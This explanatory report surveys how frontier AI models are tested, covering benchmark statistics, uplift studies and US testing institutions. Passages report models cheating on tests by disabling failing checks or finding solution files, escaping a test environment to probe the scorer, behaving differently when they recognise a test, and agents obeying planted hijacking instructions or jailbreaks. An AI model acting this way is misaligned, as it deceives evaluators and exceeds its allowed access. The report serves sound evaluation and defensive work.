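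The Network describes tuning and reporting on the same data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy is to split the questions into separate sets. Evaluators try a few questions, perhaps two to five, to see how the model behaves. They use 70 to 80 per cent to tune their prompts and settings, and hold back the remaining 20 to 30 per cent until the final run. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark can hold back a bigger share. But holding back 20 per cent of a small benchmark with 500 questions leaves only 100 for the final score, which is too few to distinguish between models that perform similarly.

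The evaluators have to record settings that readers seldom think about. The same model may have significantly different abilities depending on which company hosts it, for instance because one company has compressed it to save money. Answers vary between runs even at "temperature zero", the setting that should remove randomness. A model whose safeguards make it refuse questions about explosives gets a low score, and a reader who doesn't know that the safeguards were on may conclude that the model can't answer them.

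Elicitation can also easily introduce national bias. An evaluator who spends a week adjusting prompts for a domestic model and an afternoon on a foreign one will probably find the domestic model better, even if every reported score is accurate. A credible standard has to require similar effort for every model, or at least a record of the effort spent on each.

### Contamination, cheating and models that recognise a test

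A model has an unfair advantage if its training data contained the test questions or many questions in the same format. Evaluators call this contamination. Keeping the questions or answers private lowers the risk. Evaluators can also write new questions after the model's training ends, or reword old ones and see whether the score falls. A sharp fall suggests that the model memorized the original questions. A steady score is somewhat reassuring, though the model may have trained on similar rewordings too.

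Models can also cheat during the test. The Network lists models that searched for answers online, found solution files left in the test environment, or disabled the checks their code was failing. The usual precautions are to cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolate the environment, and scan transcripts for signs of cheating.

Even when evaluators catch the cheating, they have to decide how to count it. METR, an American non-profit, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (June 2026) put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the evaluators scored cheating.

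Evaluators can defensibly score a cheating attempt in several ways. They can count it as a failure because the model didn't do the task as set, though it might have managed the task honestly. Counting it as a success rewards the shortcut. Discarding the attempt inflates the model's score if it cheats mainly on hard tasks. A standard should pick one rule before the test and require results under the others as well, so that readers can see how much the choice affects the results. In this case METR did not consider the figures robust. It had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and two of the three figures exceed that limit.

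Cheating can also do harm outside the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* cites reports from the summer of 2026 that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR (August 2026) investigated and concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. A standard for testing agents therefore needs rules on containment.

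A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests it is being tested. An artificial scenario or an oddly tidy set of files might be enough. This matters most in tests of what a model tends to do, because good behaviour in the test may not carry over to ordinary use. It can also affect tests of what a model can do, if the model performs below its ability.

Some models write in their reasoning that they appear to be in a test, and evaluators can count how often that happens. But a model may respond to the cues without mentioning them, and the Network regards measuring this as an open research problem. Evaluators can make the test look more like normal use and compare the model's behaviour with its behaviour in real conversations, but no laboratory can yet prove that a model did not recognise a test. A standard should therefore not require such proof. For now, the sensible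 requirement is to report any signs of recognition and make weaker claims where they appear.

### Marking the answers

Software can easily check some answers, such as a number or a program that must pass a set of tests. For essays, advice or plans, evaluators often use another language model as the judge and give it a rubric that describes what each mark requires. The Network wants evaluators to compare the judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample. They can also use several judges and check how often they agree.

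A judge with a modest error rate can distort a comparison between models. Suppose it accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 5 per cent of right ones. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time scores about 61 per cent, which is close to its true score. A model that is right 20 per cent of the time scores 27 per cent, because it gives the judge many more wrong answers to accept. Evaluators can correct for this if people have also marked a large enough sample of the answers. Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's marks on all the answers with the human marks on the sample to estimate and remove the judge's average error.

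Answer keys can also be wrong. The Princeton University researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark that tests agents on customer-service tasks. The errors particularly distorted their measure of how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, because a confident, correct agent looked overconfident when the key was wrong. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent's score on this measure improved.

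The rule for combining attempts can change the score even more. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a task on each of five attempts. Its average score is 30 per cent. If evaluators count the task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the chance of a pass is 83 per cent. If they require at least three successes, it is 16 per cent. An official worried about an attacker who can try repeatedly should use the 83 per cent figure. A hospital that will act on one answer should use the 30 per cent figure, or require consistency and use the 16 per cent figure. A standard has to specify which rule applies, and reports have to state it with the score, because the score can't be interpreted without it.

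### How many questions are enough

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 independent questions correctly. Another 100 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 9.6 percentage points, so the model's true rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent.

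Now a rival model scores 66 per cent on its own separate set of 100 questions. Both scores are uncertain, so the gap between them is more uncertain than either. The standard error of the gap is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 100), or about 0.068. The 95 per cent interval for the rival's lead runs from about −7 to +19 points, so the evaluators can't tell which model is better. If the scores stayed at 60 and 66, each model would have to answer about 500 questions before the interval excluded zero.

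Even 500 questions per model is low. If the true gap between two models is 6 points, a test of that size will measure a smaller gap about half the time, and will then usually fail to show a difference. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap requires roughly 1,000 questions per model.

Comparing two models takes fewer questions if both get the same ones, because some questions are hard for everyone and this cancels out in the comparison. Suppose the two models get the same result on 80 of 100 shared questions, the rival alone solves 13, and the other model alone solves 7. The gap is still 6 points, but the interval shrinks to about plus or minus 8.7. If the pattern held, about 210 shared questions would be enough for the interval to exclude zero.

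Asking each of 100 questions five times gives less information about a model's overall ability than asking 500 different questions. Repeats reduce the noise from the model's own randomness, but the evaluators may still have happened to pick 100 easy questions. Ten questions about the same document are also not fully independent, since a model that misreads the document may get them all wrong.

NIST has published a separate document on these problems, AI 800-3. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its "generalized accuracy" on the wider set of questions they represent. The trade publication ExecutiveGov notes that the two can differ and need different calculations. The interval of 9.6 points applies to generalized accuracy. The choice of questions adds no uncertainty for someone who cares only about those 100 questions, but few people buy a model just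 to answer questions it has already been tested on.

In AI 800-3, NIST used statistical models that estimate both how hard each question is and how well each AI model does. It tested them on results from 22 leading AI models on three well-known benchmarks, and found that they often estimated uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods. This improvement depends on choosing the right statistical model, so a laboratory that uses the technique should publish its results for each question to let others try a different statistical model.

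An average score doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time. Two agents may each succeed 70 per cent of the time. If one always fails on the same tasks, its owner can keep it away from them, but if the other fails on different tasks each time, its owner can't plan around the failures. The Princeton University researchers evaluated 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary and are promoting their own measures, but their basic request is that NIST require repeated runs, and the extra runs seem cheap enough to justify this in most cases.

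When a government publishes rankings based on a short test, a country whose model came second by a few points can fairly object that the order may be due to chance.

### Secret questions and results that others can check

Another laboratory can repeat a test only if it knows what the first one did. The Network tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, the judge's logs, the model version, the hosting company, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. NIST's draft covers sharing details and data, suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual questions, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. By reading transcripts with an AI auditor, the Princeton researchers discovered that the most common rule violations in the customer-service tasks were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores could not have shown.

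If a testing standard were as open as AES, developers could train on the questions. But if a laboratory keeps the questions private, outsiders can't check whether they were fair, whether the answer key was right, or whether someone dropped the ones a domestic model did badly on.

NIST is trying a partial remedy in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, July 2026) reports that the programme will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Bordoloi (2026) describes a closed environment where researchers and developers can have models tested on data they have not seen. It starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and outside organisations can contribute their own private datasets. This protects the test questions well, but a foreign government still has to trust NIST's choice of data, and image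 analysis in genomics is quite different from the frontier risks that governments argue about.

Laboratories that keep their test questions secret can still let outsiders check their work. They can publish a sample of questions written by the same people to the same rules, so that outsiders can judge the quality and rerun that part of the test. They can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret set before the test. When they later release the questions, anyone can confirm that nobody swapped them, although the fingerprint does not show that the questions were good. They can retire a set after a year or two and publish it then. Or they can give the secret set to a second laboratory, preferably in another country, to repeat the test.

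None of this fully works if the model runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer then receives every question the laboratory sends. The laboratory needs either the developer's promise not to keep the questions or a copy of the model on neutral machines. Some questions about biological or chemical weapons will never be fit to publish, so the credibility of those tests depends largely on which other governments the tester is willing to give access to them.

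### Trust in the laboratory

A good protocol doesn't help much if readers distrust the people running it, so evaluators should be free to publish results that embarrass their own government or the company that gave them the model. A standard can require them to disclose who pays them, who chose the tests and who saw the report before publication. The body that writes the tests often has other duties. CAISI's successor, for example, has a mandate to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI is superintelligence), and foreign readers will read its results with that in mind.

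A tester's need for access to a model can conflict with its independence from the company that made it. Outsiders using the public version can test only what the company's filters let through. To find out what the model could do if someone got past the filters, they need a version without them, enough time and computing power, and ideally a view of the model's reasoning. The company controls all of this and may ask for a say over the report in return. A standard should therefore set a minimum level of access for each kind of claim. A laboratory that had only the public version, for three days, can report what it found but cannot justifiably claim that the model is unable to help with an attack.

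Other industries deal with part of the trust problem through accreditation. To meet ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, a laboratory must show that it is impartial, its staff are competent, its methods work for their purpose, it has estimated the uncertainty of its results, and its records would allow someone to repeat the work. An outside body checks this and accredits the laboratory for particular tests, so accreditation to measure lead in water does not cover testing language models. Common Criteria laboratories normally hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation.

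Accreditation is difficult for AI because an accreditation body needs a settled method to check laboratories against, and hardly any exist for frontier models. Accreditation also can't make up for a badly chosen test. A laboratory could run the virology exam perfectly, and the health ministry would still not know whether the model helps amateurs grow viruses.

ISO/IEC 17025 also calls for laboratories to compare their results with those of others. A coordinator might send the same water sample to ten laboratories and see which ones get a different answer. For AI, the coordinator would give several laboratories the same version of a model, the same questions and the same written protocol. If one reports 58 per cent and another 70, the choice of questions can't explain the difference. If repeated runs show that the model's randomness can't either, then the laboratories must have done something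 differently, and the protocol was too vague to prevent it. This comparison is about the most useful thing governments can do before asking others to adopt a standard, because it tests the protocol as well as the laboratories. If laboratories from rival countries agree, outsiders have a strong reason to believe the result.

### Keeping up with new models

A slow revision cycle would leave a standard with "saturated" benchmarks, the Network's term for tests that no longer separate the best models. NIST's comment period on AI 800-2 lasted 60 days. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and the next version, GLM-5.3, 59 days later, on 14 August, according to NIST's list of AI news.

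Standards bodies should revise different parts of a testing standard at different speeds. The rules on defining a construct, calculating an interval or recording settings should last for years, so they can go through a slow international committee. A smaller group working under those rules needs to replace the questions, the harness and the elicitation advice far more often, perhaps every few months. Evaluators should label each version of a test, because a score on version 2 may not be comparable with one on version 1. The Network recommends numbering that distinguishes a major redesign from a small addition or a bug fix.

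Fast revision creates a political problem. Foreign governments may accept a document at ISO after years of comment, then find that every quarter a laboratory they have no say in changes the part that determines the scores. They would have good reason to ask for seats in the smaller group that makes those changes too.

### Measuring how much a model helps a person

Automated benchmarks test a model on its own, but many of the most serious concerns are about what a person could do with its help. "Uplift" is how much an AI system raises a person's ability to carry out a task, which in security work means a harmful one. On 24 November 2026, CAISI's successor published a draft on measuring uplift, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces as NIST SP 2400-801. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so the draft may still change a good deal.

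A typical uplift study resembles a medical trial. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly assign them to work with a model or with only the usual resources, such as an internet search, and compare how many in each group succeed. For the health ministry in the earlier example, this would be much better evidence than an exam. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless task that needs similar skills and then have to argue that the two tasks are similar enough.

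The other problem is sample size, since each data point is a person who may need days or weeks. Suppose 5 of 50 people succeed with the internet alone and 10 of 50 succeed with the model. The success rate has doubled, from 10 to 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 points. At the same success rates, the interval would exclude zero only with nearly 100 people in each group. A small study that finds "no significant uplift" is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and a standard should prevent anyone from presenting it as showing that the model is safe.

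Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies and found methodological difficulties at every stage. Emerging remedies include test infrastructure with labelled versions and shared libraries of standard tasks. Both would make studies easier to compare across countries, but neither can do much to speed up a study, which can take months.

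### A checklist for judging a national standard

Readers can ask these questions of any government's testing standard. A test that does not clearly define what it measures fails outright, however careful the laboratory was. With most of the other gaps, the result can still be used, but with more caution.

1. What decision should the result inform, and does the document define the construct narrowly enough for two experts to agree on whether a given question belongs in the test?
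2. What evidence connects a high score with the real-world ability or harm? Look for human baselines and practical outcomes.
3. Could a stranger rerun the test from the written protocol, including the harness, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards?
4. Did every model get similar elicitation effort, and did the evaluators keep the final questions apart from the ones they used for tuning?
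5. Did they decide how to treat contamination and cheating before they saw the results, and do they show what happens under a different rule? Do they report signs that the model recognised the test?
6. How often does the automated judge disagree with people?
7. Does the report give an interval for the difference between models, as well as one for each score?
8. If the questions are secret, who outside the government has seen them?
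9. Who pays the laboratory, what access did the developer give it, and could either of them have stopped publication?
10. Does the laboratory have accreditation for this particular test, and has a laboratory in another country got the same result?
11. When does this version expire, and who can withdraw it if somebody finds a serious fault?

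## United States: the federal testing centre and its mandate on standards

NIST runs a small centre that tests frontier models for the US government. The centre has had three names under two presidents. It now also works to spread American standards and protect American companies from foreign regulation.

The Biden administration founded the centre as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow federal guidelines on testing and transparency, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

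On 29 September 2026, hours after a White House lunch with technology executives, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI", as far as the law allows. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, gives the order's number as 14434, and Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. As a result of the order, by mid-October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

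SI, the new name for AI, keeps AI's existing definition in federal law for now. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. That probably includes spam filters. The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition.

The new vocabulary could cause minor problems at SC 42, which has an agreed definition of an "AI system". NIST staff are helping to extend that terminology to generative AI. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the older term "in any applicable setting", so American officials may have to negotiate using a term they can't use at home. The practical damage is probably small, and the order doesn't bind the private experts who do much of the American drafting. But Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion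 of the technology, and a test method with a promotional name will be harder to present as neutral.

### Testing and promotion in one mandate

NIST lists six duties for the centre. It helps write guidelines and voluntary standards. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for back doors in the adversaries' models, and works with the military and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods. It also defends American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and collaborates with other NIST staff "to ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

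This ambition predates the centre's present name. On 27 March 2026 NIST (2026) briefed its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the outside body that had investigated the suspect random-number generator twelve years earlier, on CAISI's five focus areas. These were to spread AI use through the American economy, support its secure deployment, protect American AI from adversaries, track the competition with China, and "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which does most of the agency's work in standards committees, aimed to position the country "to dominate in the AI technical standards arena".

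These duties can conflict. If the centre found that an American model gives an amateur real help with a dangerous virus, and a European regulator proposed to restrict the model as a result, the centre's mandate might require it to oppose a rule based on its own evidence. The centre could still behave honestly, because the mandate only covers regulation that is burdensome and unnecessary. But if it had reported a milder result, the regulator could not easily tell whether that result reflected the model's abilities or the influence of the mandate.

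The talk of dominance may be aimed mostly at a domestic audience. In *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides from its Information Technology Laboratory, NIST promises to keep to an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary approach" and describes government agencies as one set of stakeholders among many. The United States has a single vote at SC 42, like every other participating member. The centre's draft guidance so far, on benchmark evaluations, is ordinary measurement advice that would be just as useful to a Chinese or French laboratory.

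Politics has nevertheless affected some of the technical documents. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised version as future work. Published standards refer to the framework by name, and NIST has mapped it onto several foreign and international ones. Anyone abroad who relies on it now has to consider that the next administration may change it too.

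The government also expects standards to spread through the adoption of American products. According to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House's website on the subject, whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards". An order from July 2025 accordingly promotes exports of the whole American package, "from chips to models to standards". This theory explains why a testing centre has duties to promote adoption and resist foreign rules. It is plausible for technical formats built into a product, but less convincing for safety tests, since a ministry can buy an American model and still test it by a British or Singaporean method. China's wireless standard, WAPI, also failed abroad despite the country's enormous home market.

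### How an American draft becomes an international standard

NIST can publish a guideline, such as its draft on benchmark evaluations, on its own authority. Companies may follow it immediately, but it has no standing under the WTO rule on international standards unless a standards committee approves it or a similar document.

NIST has been trying out a way to speed up the development of AI standards. People who work on these standards had repeatedly told the agency that they needed some of them urgently, and also that a much wider range of experts should take part. These requests conflict, because a committee usually gets slower as it grows. NIST's answer is the "zero draft", a text it prepares with broad public input before the formal standards process begins.

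NIST first chooses a topic and publishes a concept note or an outline. It collects comments by email and at listening sessions that outside groups organise, then writes a full draft and collects more comments. When the draft is at an advanced stage, NIST submits it to a private standards body through the usual channels. It initially proposed four topics and took up two, the testing of AI systems and the public documentation of datasets and models. By March 2026 it had published outlines for both and was working on the full drafts.

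One of the six task groups in the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium is devoted to the testing draft. The consortium was called the AI Safety Institute Consortium until late May 2026. Executive Gov reports that it began in 2023 with more than 280 organisations and that NIST has reopened it to new members. A second group is writing standard templates for documenting datasets, models and tests. The other four look for gaps in the science of evaluation, build a toolkit for assessing risks, share methods for chemical and biological security, and study the flaws of language models for intelligence analysts.

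An organisation that wants to join describes the expertise, data or products it would contribute and signs a research agreement. NIST admits qualified applicants in the order they apply. This makes membership fairly open, although a large developer can more easily spare engineers for a task group than a consumer charity can.

NIST has only partial control over a zero draft after releasing it. For example, the draft on testing might require every report to state how many attempts the model had. American companies might ask to make this a recommendation before the draft goes to SC 42, where a German delegation might want to restore the requirement and a Chinese one might want to add its own test. The published standard could then be quite different from the text that NIST's consortium discussed, although the United States would still have determined what was debated.

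NIST staff also take part in SC 42's existing projects. NIST says they have contributed to the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI, which includes two parts on red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its faults. They have also worked on performance metrics and conformity assessment schemes. For a planned standard on the format of AI incident reports, NIST provides the editor, who prepares the text for others to comment on. The agency also encourages Americans to form coalitions to "push back on ill-founded work". Blocking another country's draft takes less effort than writing one, and it can matter just as much if that draft would otherwise have become the global default.

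NIST's list of priorities puts terminology and testing methods among the topics that are urgent and mature enough to standardise. NIST judges that conformity assessment and test datasets need more scientific work first, and that explaining how a model reaches its answers needs much more. The first standards the United States exports are therefore likely to be rules for running and reporting tests, with common sets of questions and certificates that other countries could recognise coming later.

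Standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may not pass through SC 42. Companies sometimes write the technical protocols for agents outside the formal bodies, and NIST also works on these protocols. CAISI started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its request for information on agent security drew about 400 submissions.

CAISI also tests for "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI assistant will read, such as an email, and the assistant obeys them. It built an imitation of Google's office software, had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files, and published its improved test code for anyone to use. Its researchers also built a system that keeps modifying its attacks until one works, and found that fixed security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are against attackers who adapt. A standard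 with a fixed list of attacks would often overstate models' safety for the same reason.

### What developers agreed to

The centre has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on agreements. The March briefing describes memoranda of understanding that give it access to models before and after release. They also waive the companies' terms of service, which would normally forbid customers from attacking a model's safeguards. In return, the centre shares its results with the developer in confidence, to help improve the safeguards and the test methods.

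On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the government had renegotiated to fit the AI Action Plan and instructions from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, said that they would help the centre expand its work "in the public interest".

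By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That is a respectable number for a small office, and it shows that companies were cooperating. It is a weaker guide to quality, because an "evaluation" may be anything from a quick check to months of work. Outsiders have seen little of this work, and the March briefing names only the assessments of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

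This confidentiality helps the centre get versions of models without safeguards, because companies would be slower to hand them over if they expected newspapers to report the models' failings. But it does little to persuade foreign governments that the centre's methods are sound, as they can't compare their own results with 40 they have never seen.

Other federal agencies take part through a taskforce that CAISI set up, called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). In March its other members were the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Institutes of Health and the NSA. The taskforce gives the centre access to specialists in weapons and hacking whom it could not afford to employ. The centre also relies on the NSA's expertise, as NIST did with the random-number generator, although this time CAISI, which is part of NIST, chairs the group.

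A second type of agreement covers research and data. Partners include METR, the think tank RAND, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. Through them, CAISI gets access to private benchmarks and may share the versions it has improved. CSIS, whose researchers have argued for American leadership in AI evaluation, is also a partner. The centre has a separate arrangement with the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other federal agencies, so a method the two agree on could end up in federal tenders.

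### The cyber tests of August 2026

The White House gave other agencies the lead on the most sensitive tests. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a classified benchmarking process to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop the process and required them to consult NIST, among others. But the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

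The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can ask the government whether a model in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two can choose those partners together. The partners would use their early access to better defend critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

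A White House official said in early August that the framework was ready on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On 4 August, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would begin to use it. Even if the White House releases the framework, the benchmarks will probably stay secret, since the order requires the process to be classified.

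The usual reasons for keeping test questions secret apply, and developers could also train their models to do badly on a published test to stay under the threshold. But the government could publish the general method, the type of skill the test measures and the rule for setting the threshold without revealing any tasks. Unless it does, another country can't adopt the test or judge whether the NSA applied the same threshold to two competing American companies.

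A secret test may still give the United States influence among its closest allies, who could receive the results through intelligence channels and come to rely on them. The order does not specify whether foreign governments or companies can qualify as trusted partners. If they can, Washington would have a say in which of them received early access to a powerful model, which would be a considerable favour.

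### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the same day as the order on vocabulary, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which left testing to the companies. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, was not among them. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. The company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who makes a separate assessment. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and ensures that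 problems are fixed. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

The auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. If it has set its monitor to raise an alarm only when an agent attacks an outside network, the auditor can truthfully report that the alarm works, even if the agent has been sending messages to strangers. This is closer to certifying a management process than to testing a model. It could still find many problems, since a control that looks sound on paper may fail in practice, and outsiders are more willing than insiders to report the failure.

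Six audits under the accord may also be hard to compare. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Each company finds its own evaluator and, according to the Associated Press, can limit that evaluator's access or stop using it. The administration has not explained how it will check that companies keep their promises.

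The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices, and these meetings could matter more abroad than the audits. If six of the industry's most important firms settle on one way of testing agents, their foreign customers and suppliers may well adopt it before SC 42 has finished a draft. It would be an American standard, but competitors and regulators would have had little part in writing it. NIST could bring its own drafts to the meetings, which would at least let the public comment on them first.

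### Independence, money and published results

By November 2026 the centre's position looked weak. It had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was standing in. The government had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor, presumably Fall, resigned after a few months. The centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. On 8 November the AP reported that an unnamed White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

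The claim about informal reporting is based on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress a finding to please the technology industry. Nobody quoted in the report says this has happened.

The centre was never fully independent. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary serves the president, and the agreements of May 2026 already reflected the secretary's instructions. A direct line to the White House shortens the existing chain of command. The informality of that line is more worrying, because a formal instruction to delay a report leaves a document that Congress or a court can ask for later, while a telephone call may leave no record.

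Control over AI policy has also moved towards people in security or political roles. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that it answers to the president and his chief of staff, and that its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that such appointments make model safety a matter of national security and executive secrecy. He thinks consumer protection, privacy and civil rights get less attention as a result.

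The $10 million budget covers only the centre. The Information Technology Laboratory's work on standards and the specialists whom other agencies lend to TRAINS are presumably funded separately, so total federal spending on AI testing must be higher. Still, the centre has only $10 million to test models from the world's richest technology companies, write guidance, run a taskforce and represent the country abroad. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may want a competent tester, or it may prefer a federal office that works by agreement to regulators that can act without its consent.

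The halt in the centre's publishing seems to have affected mainly test results, since members of Congress began asking in August why it no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The centre continued to issue guidance. The National Law Review reports that on 16 October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions during training or testing. The draft on measuring uplift followed on 24 November, after the Associated Press's article. In late November the centre's page still featured an assessment of a Chinese model.

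These drafts are good evidence that the staff can still do technical work and that nobody has shut them down. They do not show that the centre is independent, because a guideline on statistics does not embarrass anyone. The centre's published record gives outsiders very little evidence of what it would do if a test showed, a week before release, that a leading American model was dangerous.

Some people who welcome the closer tie to the White House told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument has some merit. Access depends on the companies' goodwill, and a company will be less willing to delay a test if the president's staff are expecting the result. A larger budget would let the centre hire people able to contradict both the developers and the NSA, and might also attract a director who stays.

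But none of that money had appeared when the Associated Press published its report, and prominence in Washington won't necessarily help the centre abroad. A foreign ministry considering an American test method has no access to the centre's conversations with the White House, so it has to judge by what the centre publishes. A frank report on the failings of a leading American model would probably reassure the ministry more than another guideline.

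## United States: government tests of Chinese models

CAISI gives American developers its results in confidence but publishes its findings on their Chinese competitors, as the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it released five assessments of Chinese models, the last one jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Each model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it privately, or was about to become so.

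| Chinese model | Published | American models in the comparison | What the published results cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Capability, cost, security, political content, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Capability, political content, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Capability, cost |
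| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Capability, security, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | The "most cyber-capable" US models | Cyber capability, safeguards |

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

The first evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

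The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

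NIST also announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It based this claim on a single American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. That model cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. NIST based its performance claim, however, on whichever American model did best. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a buyer who read only the headlines might expect one American product to be both cheaper and much better.

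Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The report itself was more careful. In a disclaimer quoted by MeriTalk, it stated that including a model did not assert the model's "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general", and that the measurements had known methodological limitations.

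### How many months behind

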